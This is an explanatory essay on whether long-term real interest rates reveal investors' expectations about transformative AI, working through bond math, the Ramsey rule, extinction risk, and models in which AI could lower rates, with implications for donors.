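# Real interest rates as evidence about transformative AI timelines, and what they imply for donors who invest

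## Bond yields, real interest rates and the forecasting question

A real interest rate is the return on lending minus expected inflation. Governments borrow for thirty years or more, and investors trade that debt daily, so anyone can look up the real return that lenders now accept for tying up their money that long. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that this return is evidence about artificial intelligence. If investors thought that AI would soon make people enormously richer, or kill them, few would want to save for the distant future, and long-term real interest rates would be far higher than they are.

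### Bonds, prices and yields

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell. The borrower promises payments on set dates, the last of which is the bond's maturity. The promise stays the same, but the price at which investors trade the bond changes daily. The yield is the annual return a buyer gets by paying today's price and holding the bond to maturity.

Zero-coupon bonds, which make a single payment at the end, are the easiest to reason about. Suppose the US government promises $100 in thirty years. A buyer who pays $55.21 earns a yield of 2% a year, because $55.21 growing at 2% for thirty years comes to $100. If buyers start to insist on 3%, the most they will pay for the same promise is $41.20. The yield has risen by one percentage point and the price has dropped by a quarter. The $100 payment is fixed, so a new buyer can earn more only by paying less. The SEC, the US securities regulator,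 tells savers in its *Investor Bulletin* that prices and interest rates move in opposite directions even for Treasury bonds, which are US federal government debt.

The longer a bond has to run, the more a change in yield affects its price. The same rise from 2% to 3% takes only about 9% off the price of a zero-coupon bond with ten years to run. When yields jump, people who hold very long bonds therefore lose a lot, and people who have bet against those bonds gain as much. If the thirty-year yield were badly wrong, the first investor to notice could make a lot of money. Traders measure small changes in yield in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point, so a rise from 2% to 2.1% is ten basis points.

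### From nominal to real

Most bonds are nominal, meaning that the borrower promises a number of dollars, regardless of what those dollars will buy when they are paid. A nominal yield of 5% when investors expect 3% inflation is a real yield of roughly 2%. Nobody can observe expected inflation directly, so researchers who start with nominal yields have to estimate it. Chow and colleagues blame bad estimates for much of the confusion in earlier research on real rates.

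TIPS, or Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, make the estimate unnecessary. As the U.S. Treasury explains in *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, the principal (the sum that the government owes at the end) goes up and down over the life of the bond, and every six months the government pays a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted principal. Take $1,000 of TIPS with a 2% rate, in a year when consumer prices rise by 3%. The principal becomes $1,030, and 2% of that is $20.60 instead of $20. Principal and interest both keep up with prices, so the yield on TIPS measures a return in purchasing power. (There is a small wrinkle. At maturity the holder gets the original principal if prices have fallen overall, a guarantee that makes TIPS worth slightly more than a pure inflation-linked promise.)

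The Treasury sells TIPS with maturities of five, ten and thirty years. According to the U.S. Treasury's *History of Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, it held the first auction in January 1997 and replaced the twenty-year version with a thirty-year one in 2009. So the direct record of American real rates is about three decades long. It covers the end of the 1990s internet boom but no economic change comparable to an industrial revolution.

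### Forward rates and the term premium

A thirty-year yield is an average over thirty years, but someone who wonders about AI in the 2050s cares mostly about the later years. Comparing bonds of different maturities can isolate those years. Suppose twenty-year bonds yield 2% and thirty-year bonds yield 2.5%. A dollar in the first grows to about $1.49 after twenty years, and a dollar in the second grows to about $2.10 after thirty. Getting from $1.49 to $2.10 in the last ten years takes a return of about 3.5% a year, which is the forward rate for years 20 to 30. If investors expected an upheaval in that decade and not before, the forward rate would move much more than the thirty-year yield.

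Forward rates reflect expected future interest rates plus compensation for risk. Someone who lends for thirty years may need to sell early, after yields have risen and the bond's price has fallen sharply. Investors therefore usually want an extra return, called the term premium, for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. TIPS are also harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds, so buyers may ask for a liquidity premium.

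Both premiums vary over time. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, write that this makes it much harder to use forward real yields to measure r\*, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances passed. They remove the premiums with four statistical models, and still call uncertainty about the models a serious challenge. Chow and colleagues used the raw yields in 2023. How much the premiums matter depends on the question. A premium of one percentage point would hardly affect a judgment about whether real rates are near 2% or near 20%, but could easily obscure whether AI news moved rates by ten basis points.

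### What counts as transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, who used it informally in 2016 for AI that changes the course of human history at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) define "aligned" transformative AI as technology that causes global GDP to grow by more than 30% a year, and "unaligned" AI as technology that causes human extinction. The labels refer to the alignment problem, which is how to ensure that AI systems smarter than people pursue goals that match human values.

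The 30% threshold comes from Tom Davidson's 2021 report on what he called explosive growth. In a March 2026 interview for the Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin described it as a very rough benchmark for a tenfold speed-up. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in under three years and is nearly fourteen times as large after ten.

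These definitions leave out a wide range of intermediate outcomes. AI that raised American growth to 5% would not qualify as transformative, even though growth would be faster than in the boom of the late 1990s, and Halperin accepts that growth of 5% would be hard to infer from interest rates. AI that permanently took power away from people without killing them would not qualify as unaligned. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers for its median 10% risk, but one survey question covered both that outcome and extinction.

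Both definitions also concern output and survival rather than what AI systems can do. One could instead define transformative AI as technology able to perform every cognitive task people perform. Chow and colleagues consider this definition and conclude that the choice doesn't matter for their purposes, since such technology would plausibly accelerate growth very quickly. That is a substantial economic assumption. Someone who rejects it, perhaps because they expect construction or regulation to hold growth back, can take low interest rates as evidence against 30% growth but learn little from them about how capable AI will be.

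Some researchers use a lower bar. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, call any AI transformative if it has a large and sustained impact on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk. Evidence that investors believe in transformative AI in this sense does not necessarily show that they expect growth anywhere near 30%.

### The argument of January 2023

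Chow and colleagues began with the motive to save. People who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. If either belief were common, people would save less, and real interest rates would rise until enough of them were willing to lend. Yet the US thirty-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. This suggested either that transformative AI is unlikely in the next thirty to fifty years, and bond prices correctly reflect this, or that investors are radically underestimating how soon it will come. In the second case, Chow and colleagues estimated that bonds are mispriced by $1 trillion or more in the Treasury market alone. They thought the evidence was most decisive against timelines of ten years or less.

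Low rates imply either long timelines or a mistaken market only if the argument's first step is right, which is that expecting transformative AI would raise rates. If it wouldn't, low rates would be compatible with any timeline and a well-informed market. Some of the criticism targets this step. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, for instance, summarised the argument in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) and then objected that economic growth "is not really one thing".

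One reason to look at the bond market is that direct forecasts of transformative AI disagreed widely. Chow and colleagues collected the best known in their November 2023 paper. Ajeya Cotra compared trends in computing power with estimates of how much computation the human brain does. In 2020 she put the median arrival date at 2050, with a 10% chance of arrival before 2030 and a 20% chance of none before 2100. Two years later she moved the median to 2040. In a survey of AI researchers and economists about human-level machine intelligence, the median AI researcher gave a date before 2050 and the median economist gave one after 2070. There was no obvious way to decide whom to trust, and transformative AI has so few precedents that past cases offer little help.

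Investors can lose a lot of money if they are wrong about the next thirty years of interest rates, whereas survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong about 2050. Commentary such as The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) gives this as the reason to look at prices, which pool, through trade, the views of many people who are risking money on what they believe. An investor who becomes convinced that real rates will soar can sell long-term bonds or borrow at today's fixed rate. She profits if she is right, and her selling pushes bond prices down and yields up, so yields come to reflect some of what she knows. Christensen and Rudebusch rely on the same premise when they study how bonds respond to news. They assume that people with money at stake have a strong incentive to work out quickly what the news means.

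People other than bond investors also have money at stake. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin pointed out that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, on the belief that something like another industrial revolution is close. He prefers interest rates to share prices because rapid growth and extinction would both push rates up, whereas growth might raise share prices and extinction would make shares worthless.

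The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can use that information to beat the market reliably. Chow and colleagues call it a reasonable prior, which is weaker than saying that bond prices must be right about AI. People who expect AI soon tend to dispute that the hypothesis holds in this case.

The answer matters to donors because the return on invested money determines how much more they could give by waiting, and the date of transformative AI may determine how long waiting makes sense. Chow and colleagues add that donors who think investors are wrong could borrow cheaply now to fund work such as AI safety research, or bet on rising rates and have more to give later.

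### Four versions of the paper

The argument has changed since it first appeared, and critics are not always responding to the same version. *AGI and the EMH* (Halperin, Mazlish and Chow 2023) was first published on January 10, 2023 as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with donors and researchers who work on AI risk. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and EMH the efficient market hypothesis.) The finding is in the rest of the title: "markets are not expecting aligned or unaligned AI in the next 30 years". The post won one of the $50,000 first prizes in the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest on AI worldviews.

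By November 2023 the post had become an academic paper, marked preliminary. The paper worked through several families of economic models and added inflation forecasts from 89 countries, which made it possible to calculate real rates in places without inflation-linked bonds. The post had stated what investors expect, but the paper concluded that monitoring real interest rates is a promising way to forecast AI timelines. This claim is about method, so it would still hold if rates rose a lot.

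*Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, a further revision of the paper, appeared in December 2024. Its abstract gives most weight to evidence that, contrary to other recent studies, higher long-term growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates.

The latest revision dates from June 2026. Andrews and Farboodi, who updated their own paper a month later, report that it keeps the central result that expected growth and existential risk affect interest rates in the same way. They say it also qualifies this result, because AI could make people more uncertain about their future consumption, and the extra precautionary saving would lower rates. An appendix lists models in which investors could expect faster growth from AI while real yields stayed flat or fell. The forum post had said that explosive growth would cause high real rates "under every mainstream economic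 model".

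## Why expected growth or extinction should raise long-term rates

The claim about mainstream models rests on a calculation that starts with one person deciding whether to spend one more dollar this year or lend it. If she lends it at a real rate r, she will have 1 + r dollars' worth of goods next year. Her decision depends on how much she values goods next year compared with goods now.

### The Euler equation

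That comparison depends on impatience and marginal utility. People value a benefit less only because it comes later, so economists multiply next year's benefits by a factor β, slightly below 1. Marginal utility, written u′(C), is the benefit from one more unit of consumption to someone who already consumes C. It falls as C rises, because people meet their most pressing needs first.

Giving up a dollar today costs her u′(C₀), where C₀ is this year's consumption. Lending it gains her β(1 + r)u′(C₁), averaged over the various levels C₁ that next year's consumption might take. If the gain is bigger than the cost, she should lend more. As she does, she consumes less now and more later, so a dollar today becomes more valuable to her and a dollar next year less so. She stops when the two are equal:

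u′(C₀) = β(1 + r) E[u′(C₁)]

E stands for the probability-weighted average. This equation is called the Euler equation, and Chow and colleagues describe some version of it as the core of every model of how economies change over time.

An individual takes the interest rate as given and adjusts her spending, but for the world as a whole, the interest rate adjusts to how much there is to consume. Chow and colleagues assume for simplicity that this amount is fixed each year, like a harvest that nobody can store. If everyone learns that next year's harvest will be enormous, they will all want to borrow against it, but nobody can eat next year's grain this year. The interest rate has to rise until people no longer want to borrow against it, while total spending stays the same.

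In a real economy, people can bring some consumption forward by investing less and letting the stock of machines and buildings run down. This partly limits the rise in the interest rate at first, but it also makes capital scarcer, which raises the return on what remains.

### The Ramsey rule

Getting a number from the Euler equation requires specifying how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. The usual choice is u′(C) = C^(−1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, a measure of how readily people shift consumption over time when interest rates change. With σ = 1, marginal utility is 1/C, so doubling a person's consumption halves the value they get from another dollar.

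Suppose that σ is 1 and she knows she will consume 30% more next year. An extra dollar next year is then worth only 1/1.30 as much to her as a dollar today, or about 77 cents. She needs 30% interest to make up for this. If impatience alone would make her ask for 1%, she needs 1.30 × 1.01 = 1.313 dollars back for each dollar she saves, an interest rate of about 31%.

For any σ, the same steps give 1 + r = (1/β)(C₁/C₀)^(1/σ). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With ρ for the rate of impatience (pure time preference) and g for the growth rate of consumption, the result is the Ramsey rule:

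r = ρ + g/σ

(In the 2023 forum post σ stands for the inverse of this σ, so the rule appears there as r = ρ + σg. The two say the same thing.)

The November 2023 paper sets σ = 1 and ρ = 1%. Growth of 1% per person then gives a real rate of 2%, close to the rate advanced economies had, while growth of 30% gives 31%. Real rates in the data behind the forum post never went above 5%.

The predicted rate depends heavily on σ, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. Growth of 30% gives a rate of 16% at σ = 2 and 151% at σ = 0.2. The higher figure deserves little weight, since the same σ would give a rate of 6% in an economy growing at an ordinary 1%. But even at σ = 2, anyone who accepts the rule and is certain of 30% growth has to expect interest rates far above any in the modern record.

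Firms' demand for funds can also raise rates. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin described saving behaviour as the introductory version of the story and added that companies borrowing to build data centres are probably raising rates already. A trader of global interest rates at a large hedge fund, commenting on Halperin and colleagues' post, thought this was the only real channel. On that view, growth raises rates only when businesses must borrow heavily to achieve it, as they would to build humanoid robots. Software that costs nothing to copy might bring growth without a surge in borrowing. This is a fair point about investment, but under the Ramsey rule growth raises rates even without investment, as in the harvest economy, where nobody builds anything. The trader also accepted that if the gains were evenly spread, people would plausibly want to consume more now, which is the rule's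 mechanism.

### Adding the risk of extinction

Now suppose that there is a probability δ each year that everyone dies. Money lent today is useful next year only if people are alive to spend it, so the benefit side of the Euler equation shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ:

u′(C₀) = β(1 − δ)(1 + r) E[u′(C₁)]

For small risks, the Ramsey rule becomes r = ρ + δ + g/σ, where δ is the annual risk of extinction. An extra percentage point of this risk adds one percentage point to the interest rate, whatever the value of σ. The text of the November 2023 paper also defines δ as the probability of death, but δ in its equation is the probability of survival. The equation contains βδ, and the explanation underneath treats a lower δ as a higher risk of death.

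The forum post gives the example of someone who expects a 50% chance of human extinction next year and, otherwise, the same income as now. At an interest rate of zero, she would gladly borrow $10, because there is a 50% chance she will never repay it. She becomes indifferent to borrowing only when she must repay $20, an interest rate of 100%.

A person who expects to die may keep saving for her children, and Halperin's version of the argument in the interview assumes that she does not want to leave a bequest. The argument doesn't need that assumption in the case of extinction, because there would be no heirs.

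A term for catastrophe also appears outside the AI debate, in the version of the Ramsey rule that the British government uses to value the future benefits of public projects. Freeman and Groom (2026) examined this rule for the Treasury in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. The current rate of 3.5% is the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (with a coefficient of one) and 1% for catastrophic risk. The rule is meant for judging public spending, not forecasting bond yields, and Freeman and Groom warn against taking it too literally.

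They also recommend subtracting half a point for catastrophes that people survive. A deep depression leaves people alive but poor, so a bond that still pays out is worth a great deal to them. Fear of a depression therefore makes people save more, which lowers the safe interest rate. *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006) uses this mechanism to explain why safe rates have been so low, calibrating the risk to the world wars and the Great Depression. The extinction term doesn't cover an AI disaster that left most people alive but much poorer, and if investors feared one, yields could fall.

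### When nobody knows the date

The 31% figure assumes that everyone knows what growth will be. Real investors don't know when or whether transformative AI will arrive, and this uncertainty changes the numbers by a surprising amount. The example below is original arithmetic, not a result from any of the papers. It keeps σ = 1 and ρ = 1% and uses continuous compounding, meaning interest accrues at every moment instead of once a year.

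In this example, consumption grows at 1% a year for twenty years, then either continues at 1% or jumps to 30%. If the jump is certain, the interest rate is 2% for twenty years and 31% for the next ten, so a thirty-year bond yields the average, 11.7%. If the chance of a jump is one half, the bond yields 4.1%, which is lower than the midpoint of about 6.8% between 11.7% and the 2% yield with no jump.

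| Chance that 30% growth starts in year 20 | Price today of $100 in year 30 | Thirty-year yield | Forward rate, years 20 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $54.88 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | $49.70 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 50% | $28.95 | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| 90% | $8.21 | 8.3% | 21.0% |
| 100% | $3.02 | 11.7% | 31.0% |

This is because investors average prices, not yields. If growth stays ordinary, the promise of $100 in year 30 is worth $54.88 today. If the boom comes, people in year 30 will be about 25 times richer, so another $100 will matter little to them and the promise is worth $3.02 today. The average of the two prices is $28.95. Nearly all of that comes from the ordinary-growth case, where an extra $100 would matter more.

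The yield on a twenty-year bond is 2% in every row because it reflects only what investors expect to happen before the bond matures. The forward rate for years 20 to 30, which excludes the first 20 uneventful years, reaches 8.4% when the chance is one half.

Extinction would affect the bond's price in almost the same way as abundance, because $100 is of no use to people who are dead and of very little use to people who are extremely rich. If the 50% chance in year 20 were of extinction instead of abundance, the bond would be worth half of $54.88, or $27.44, and would yield 4.3% instead of 4.1%.

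This suggests a short formula. Let P be the probability that either abundance or extinction arrives by year T, when the bond pays out. The payoff is worth almost nothing in those worlds, so the bond's price is roughly 1 − P times what it would otherwise have been. Spreading that loss over T years gives the most that the prospect can add to the yield:

extra yield = −ln(1 − P)/T

A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years adds at most 0.35 percentage points to the thirty-year yield. A 10% chance within ten years adds up to 1.05 points to the ten-year yield, three times as much, because the same loss is spread over a third of the time. If the risk is the same every year, the formula gives that annual risk (for small risks, the δ of the Ramsey rule).

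Andrews and Farboodi derive the same expression more formally. Their model has an unknown date after which owning assets no longer affects anyone's welfare, either because of an existential disaster or because consumption has become unlimited. A bond's yield then depends on the probability that the bond matures before that date, and the price is the same whichever of the two events people expect.

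The formula is exact for extinction, as long as expectations about the ordinary future stay the same. It gives only an upper limit for abundance, which can be well above the true figure because growth takes time to make people rich. If 30% growth began only in year 29, people in year 30 would be about a third richer than otherwise, and a thirty-year bond would keep three quarters of its value.

The fuller model in the forum post is a good check on the formula. It combines annual chances of AI arriving, which rise from 2% to 4%, with a chance that the AI is unaligned. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance of unaligned AI from 0% to 100%, the thirty-year real rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Their annual chances of AI arriving compound to about 63% over thirty years. With P at 63%, the formula adds 3.3 points to the 2.8% that their model gives without AI. With annual compounding, the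 total is 6.3%, which matches their rate when any AI that arrives is certain to be unaligned.

So a long-term yield can show that investors expect something drastic, but not whether they expect it to be good or bad. It also reflects confident beliefs much more clearly than moderate ones. In the table, going from no chance to an even chance adds about two percentage points to the thirty-year yield, while going from 90% to certainty adds more than three. Many people would call a 10% chance of transformative AI within thirty years a radical view, yet it adds only about a third of a point to the yield, less than the plausible size of the term premium.

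### Borrowing limits and generations

The argument so far treats the economy as one immortal household that can borrow as much as it likes. Most people can't borrow against wealth they expect to have. If a nurse is sure that AI will make her wealthy in fifteen years, no bank will lend her the money now, so her expectations might seem to have no effect on interest rates.

Chow and colleagues answer with a benchmark from the economist Iván Werning, in which households face income risks of their own and, in the limiting case, each spends exactly what it earns. If those personal risks don't vary with the state of the economy, the rule becomes

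r = ρ + g/σ − γ₁

where γ₁ is a positive number reflecting the risk facing whoever most wants to save. The interest rate has to satisfy that person. She isn't trying to borrow, so the borrowing limit doesn't bind her, and if she expects to be richer she has less reason to save, just as before. Borrowing limits lower the level of the rate and leave the effect of growth on it unchanged.

The lower level helps because the simple rule tends to give rates that are too high. The forum post's model gave 2.8% even with no prospect of AI, when the actual thirty-year real rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's simplicity and note that precautionary saving would narrow it. The gap is a reason to trust the rule more for changes in rates than for their level.

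Higher future consumption still raises the rate, other things equal, if personal risks rise and fall with the economy. But the size of the effect then depends on how closely the keenest saver's income follows everyone else's.

Overlapping-generations models also drop the immortal household. In the November 2023 paper's version, people live for two periods, σ is 1, and r = ρ + g + γ₄, where γ₄ depends on population growth and capital's share of income. Growth again raises the rate one for one, but through a slightly different mechanism. In the textbook form of this model, the young save the same share of their wages whatever growth they expect. Faster productivity growth spreads the capital they have saved over a more productive workforce, so capital is scarcer relative to its uses and earns more. A higher risk of death also raises the rate, as before, because the young save less for an old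 age they may not reach.

In all these versions, growth makes a future dollar less valuable to the people who set the interest rate. Growth may not have this effect if it is too uncertain, if people care mostly about their relative position, if new goods keep money valuable, or if the gains go to others. In those cases, the expectation of aligned AI may not raise long-term rates.

### Why the business cycle looks different

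It may seem backwards that high interest rates can be a sign of fast growth, because the economy slows when a central bank raises rates.

A central bank can change the real rate because prices and wages take time to adjust. If every price could change at once, raising the nominal rate by a percentage point would raise inflation by a point too, and the real rate would stay the same. In practice many prices are fixed for months, so the real rate goes up. Borrowing then costs more, people put off spending, and consumption drops immediately.

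The Euler equation still holds during this episode. A higher real rate goes with faster consumption growth from now on, and consumption grows faster here because it first falls and then recovers. A high real rate and a weak economy therefore appear in the data in the same year.

The economy slows when the real rate is above the natural rate, the rate that would prevail if prices were flexible. Short-term rates can therefore have a negative relationship with next year's growth even if the Ramsey rule is right. Over ten or thirty years, prices have time to adjust and actual rates have to follow the natural rate, which expected growth is one of the main factors in determining. Chow and colleagues use long-term rates for this reason.

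### Would people facing doom spend more?

Many people find the extinction half of the argument psychologically implausible. They doubt that anyone who feared the end of the world would borrow money to enjoy themselves.

One objection is based on "playing to your outs", an idea from card games. A losing player should assume that the next card will be the one she needs, because otherwise nothing she does will matter. Likewise, people who fear extinction should plan for the futures in which it doesn't happen. The borrower who gets $10 now and owes $20 next year if the world survives should therefore ignore the case where it ends, since she will be dead with or without the loan. If the world survives, she is $10 worse off. On this view the loan is a bad deal, and the risk of extinction doesn't affect the rate at which she would borrow.

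The analogy fails because a card player gets nothing for the hands she played before losing, whereas people enjoy what they consume this year even if there is no next year. In the Euler equation, futures that end in extinction already drop out of the repayment side, but the $10 counts in full because the borrower spends it before she knows which future she is in. The objection holds only if the extra money is useless to her in the meantime. That may be nearly true with one day's notice, since there is only so much anyone can enjoy in a day, but it isn't true with ten years' notice. Someone who would rather use the money to reduce the danger also wants it now, so her wish to borrow pushes rates up in the same way.

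A stronger form of the objection is that people gain little by rearranging their spending. Suppose someone has $3.2 million to live on for forty years, or $80,000 a year, earns no interest and has no impatience. She learns that there is a 50% chance of the world ending in ten years. With σ = 1, her best plan is to spend $128,000 a year for ten years and, if the world survives, $64,000 a year after that. Switching to this plan is worth about as much to her as spending 6% more every year under the old one. She might well not bother, because the gain is modest and she would have to cut her spending by a fifth in the future she hopes for.

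But to make her content with $80,000 a year throughout, a bond maturing just after the ten years would have to pay about 7% a year. Even if a person would gain little by changing her spending, it can take a much higher interest rate to stop her from wanting to. In the harvest economy, too, the rate rises even though total spending stays the same. The theory can therefore be consistent with people who worry about AI not living extravagantly. Evidence that savers don't change their plans when the risk rises and rates stay low would undermine it.

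Another critic, in the comments on Halperin and colleagues' post, agreed that someone certain of doom in 2030 shouldn't bother saving for retirement, but doubted that market rates would therefore rise. If everyone wanted to borrow, perhaps nobody would lend, and the critic saw no reliable way to predict rates when supply and demand both broke down. New lending might indeed dry up, but somebody has to own the government bonds that already exist. If most of their owners would rather have the money now, the price must fall until someone is willing to hold them, which raises their yield.

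## Models in which advanced AI leaves rates flat or lowers them

Several economists have built models in which the prospect of faster growth doesn't raise interest rates. Some were trying to explain Andrews and Farboodi's finding that Treasury yields fell around the release of new AI models.

### Uncertain growth

The simple Ramsey rule leaves out precautionary saving, which increases as people become less sure how much they will have to spend. With σ = 0.5, marginal utility is 1/C². Suppose someone is equally likely to consume 20% more or 20% less next year. Compared with a dollar today, an extra dollar next year would be worth 0.69 times as much to her in the good case and 1.56 times as much in the bad case. The average is 1.13, so she values next year's dollar 13% more than today's, even though her expected consumption is unchanged.

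Chow and colleagues add this effect to the rule for the case where the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Here g is average growth and Var is its variance, the square of the standard deviation. In this example, ρ is 1% and σ is 0.5. If growth averages 1% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the rate is 2.9%. If AI doubles average growth to 2% and raises the standard deviation to 12 points, the extra growth adds 2 points to the rate and the extra uncertainty subtracts 2.8, so the rate falls to 2.1%.

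Uncertainty would have to be far greater to keep explosive growth from raising the rate. With the same ρ and σ, average growth of 30% leaves the rate at 2.9% only if the standard deviation of growth is about 54 percentage points. Consumption would then fall by more than a fifth in about one year out of six.

Uncertainty about AI lowers rates only if AI might leave people poorer than they would otherwise have been, perhaps through a war or a financial collapse. If news raises consumption in some futures and lowers it in none, the interest rate rises, however wide the range of outcomes. In the earlier example, investors were very uncertain, with even odds on ordinary growth and on a boom, and those odds raised the thirty-year yield from 2.0% to 4.1%.

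If the damage would be lasting, though, a fairly modest threat can be enough to lower long-term yields. The formula treats each year's growth as independent, so good and bad years partly cancel. If people are instead unsure what the permanent growth rate will be, nothing cancels, and the deduction from the yield grows in proportion to the bond's maturity. With ρ and σ as before, if the permanent growth rate has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 points, a one-year bond yields 4.9% and a thirty-year bond 2.6%. Both would yield 3% if growth were certain to be 1%. The expected growth rate can therefore double while the thirty-year yield falls, provided that investors see about a one-in-six chance that consumption will shrink for thirty years.

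Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate how the two forces balance. They infer long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk, from how much technology firms are investing. In their model σ is 1, so a rise in growth from 2% to 7% would add five percentage points to the safe interest rate if it were certain. With the risk included, the rate rises by only about half a point. (They set people's aversion to risk separately from σ, which the formula above doesn't allow.) On these numbers, uncertainty could offset most of the effect on interest rates of growth more than tripling, though 7% growth is still far short of 30%.

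### New and better goods

Nicholas Decker, quoted by Marginal Revolution in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing." He points out that growth can mean more units of the same goods, but also goods that nobody could buy before. Television sets have become both cheaper and much better. If goods improve greatly while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more satisfaction later than it does now, and people will want to save more. In that case, falling interest rates could be a sign that AGI is coming.

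For goods that merely get better, the argument depends on σ. Suppose that everything a person buys becomes twice as good at the same price, and that this is as useful to her as having twice as much of it. Each dollar now buys twice as much, but any addition matters less to her because she is already better supplied. With σ = 1, the two effects cancel and a dollar is worth the same as before. With σ = 0.5, it is worth half as much, so rates still rise. Decker's conclusion requires the dollar to gain value, which happens only if σ is above 1.

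The argument is even weaker for TIPS. Statisticians try to count quality improvements as price declines. To the extent that they succeed, payments on TIPS shrink as goods improve, and the holder doesn't get the benefit that Decker describes. The argument therefore applies to nominal bonds, but it applies to TIPS only to the extent that the price index misses the improvements.

Entirely new goods are a more serious problem for the Ramsey rule. Someone who has enough food and clothing might still pay a lot for a treatment that adds twenty healthy years to her life, and if the treatment will exist only in 2045, she wants to have money then. Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 result by the economist Philip Trammell that new goods can keep marginal utility high forever, even if consumption grows without limit. Andrews and Farboodi list a 2019 model by Scanlon in the same group.

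A stripped-down version, much simpler than Trammell's, shows what this requires. Suppose people divide their spending equally among n kinds of goods, and the value of another dollar spent on one kind depends only on how much they already spend on that kind. Marginal utility then depends on spending per kind, C/n. If the number of kinds grows at a rate v, the rule becomes

r = ρ + (g − v)/σ

With σ = 1, ρ = 1% and growth of 30%, the rate is 31% if no new goods appear and 21% if the number of goods grows by 10% a year. It stays at 1% only if the number of goods grows as fast as spending. A few valuable inventions would therefore reduce but not eliminate the effect of explosive growth on interest rates, unless they could absorb most of people's spending. Life-extending medicine might absorb that much, at least if it stayed expensive.

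### Caring about relative position

A person who cares only about how she compares with others gains nothing when everyone becomes richer together. Chow and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which well-being depends entirely on the difference between a person's own consumption and the average. Growth that lifts everyone equally leaves that difference alone, so a future dollar keeps its value and the interest rate doesn't move. Economists call this an external habit. (With an internal habit, where people compare their consumption with their own past, faster growth still raises rates.)

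The exception is narrow because it requires people to subtract all of average consumption from their own when they judge how well off they are. If they subtract only 90%, the remaining tenth of their consumption grows at the same rate as the economy, so the Ramsey rule applies in full. The exception also requires people to care about the gap in dollars. If they care about the ratio, then in an economy where everyone is twice as rich, it takes twice as many dollars to get 10% ahead of the neighbours. A dollar is then worth half as much to them, and the Ramsey rule applies with σ = 1. Status seems more likely to depend on ratios, since an extra $10,000 a year raises status less among millionaires than among nurses.

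### Why extinction would still raise rates

New goods and competition for status can keep a future dollar valuable only if people are alive to spend it. Even if new goods cancelled the whole effect of growth on the interest rate, the extinction term δ would still raise it.

In these models, low rates are not evidence for or against abundance, but they are still evidence against a high risk of extinction. That evidence is weaker if something else is lowering rates at the same time. For example, if precautionary saving lowered the rate by two percentage points and fear of extinction raised it by two, the rate would look normal.

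### Workers who save in bonds

When people's consumption grows at different rates, the safe interest rate depends on how fast the holders of safe bonds expect their own consumption to grow, not on the average. A translator who expects AI to take her work has good reason to save, however fast the economy grows. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, an economy growing at 11% would have an interest rate of 12% if everyone shared the gains. If bondholders instead expected their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, they would lend at a rate of zero.

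*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, a paper by New York University economist Caleb Maresca, models an economy in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% but lowers the risk-free rate to near zero (abstract reprinted under the same title by Marginal Revolution, 2026). The equity premium, the extra return investors get for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%. Bond yields fall only slightly in anticipation of AGI, at every maturity and even if firms adopt AI very quickly, so Maresca advises caution in using them as a signal.

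The paper's explanation, quoted in Blockworks' financial newsletter *AI could send interest rates higher*, is that workers without access to risky investments "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", and all this money goes into safe assets. Werning's benchmark for economies with borrowing limits doesn't apply to these workers, because the technology that speeds up growth also takes away their wages.

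At a safe rate near zero, shareholders would want to borrow from these workers to buy more shares, which return over 20 percentage points more. That borrowing would push the rate back up unless something limited it, such as the risk of ruin if shares fell or a limit on how much they can borrow. The workers must also stay out of shares despite the premium, although many ordinary savers can buy an index fund or already own shares through a pension. And the workers need enough savings to push up the price of Treasuries. The mechanism is plausible for people with some savings and a strong fear of losing them, but it is unclear whether they would outweigh everyone else in the bond market.

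### Owners who save more

Interest rates could also fall because AI makes the rich richer and the rich save more. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which workers spend their wages and capitalists own everything, including the AI that takes over some of the workers' tasks. Capitalists value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. Their well-being each year is log c + θW, where c is their consumption, W is their wealth and θ is how strongly they value wealth itself.

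This wish changes the Euler equation to

r = ρ − θc + (growth rate of c)

In a steady state, consumption has stopped growing and capitalists spend exactly what their wealth earns, so c = rW. Putting this into the equation gives

r = ρ/(1 + θW)

The interest rate falls as capitalists get richer. If ρ is 4% and θW is 1, the rate is 2%. If their wealth then triples, the rate drops to 1%. This can happen without making workers worse off. In Caballero's model, firms add ordinary machinery along with AI, and wages rise even though workers receive a smaller share of income.

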